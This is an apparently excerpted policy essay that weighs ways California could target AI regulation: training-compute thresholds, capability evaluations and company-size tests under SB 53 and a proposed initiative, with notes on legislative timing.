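Supporters of the present compute limit value its simplicity. A company knows in advance whether a rule applies to it, and small companies can ignore the subject. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* takes this view of SB 53, though it adds that the law's value will depend on whether California keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. But a limit that misses most of a leading developer's models has become very narrow.

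Lowering the limit to 10^25 FLOP would fix that quickly, and Anthropic would apply the change only to large developers to spare the small ones. David Sacks is right that this limit is far below the compute used to train the leading models, but his objection isn't decisive because McCandlish's figures imply that very capable models can also be trained with far less. The fix would be temporary, however. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, lowering the limit tenfold would offset only about two years of progress.

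Capability measures directly assess what worries regulators, which is why Kaplan and California's 2025 expert group both favour them. But they are expensive, their results arrive late, and they depend on tests that someone must keep replacing. They would work best on models already selected by a cheaper measure, and compute remains the cheapest available.

A regulator that targets the company does not have to decide which of its models matters. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed initiative, goes furthest in this approach. Its tests of size include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, annual AI research spending above $500 million, more than 500 employees working on AI, and 10^26 FLOP. It also has a separate capability requirement. A large company would find such a rule hard to escape, but the rule would miss a small team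 that distilled a dangerous model, and a rich company with harmless products might meet some of its tests.

Most of these approaches can coexist, and California's plan already mixes several. Its recommendations have no legal force until legislators act on them, as UA.News reported in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The Legislature returns on 7 December 2026. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, welcomed the plan but did not mention the cap on automated research. Unless legislators use an urgency measure or a special session, a law they pass in 2027 will not take effect until January 2028. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the trend Epoch AI found, the largest training runs would by then use nearly six times as much as they do now.
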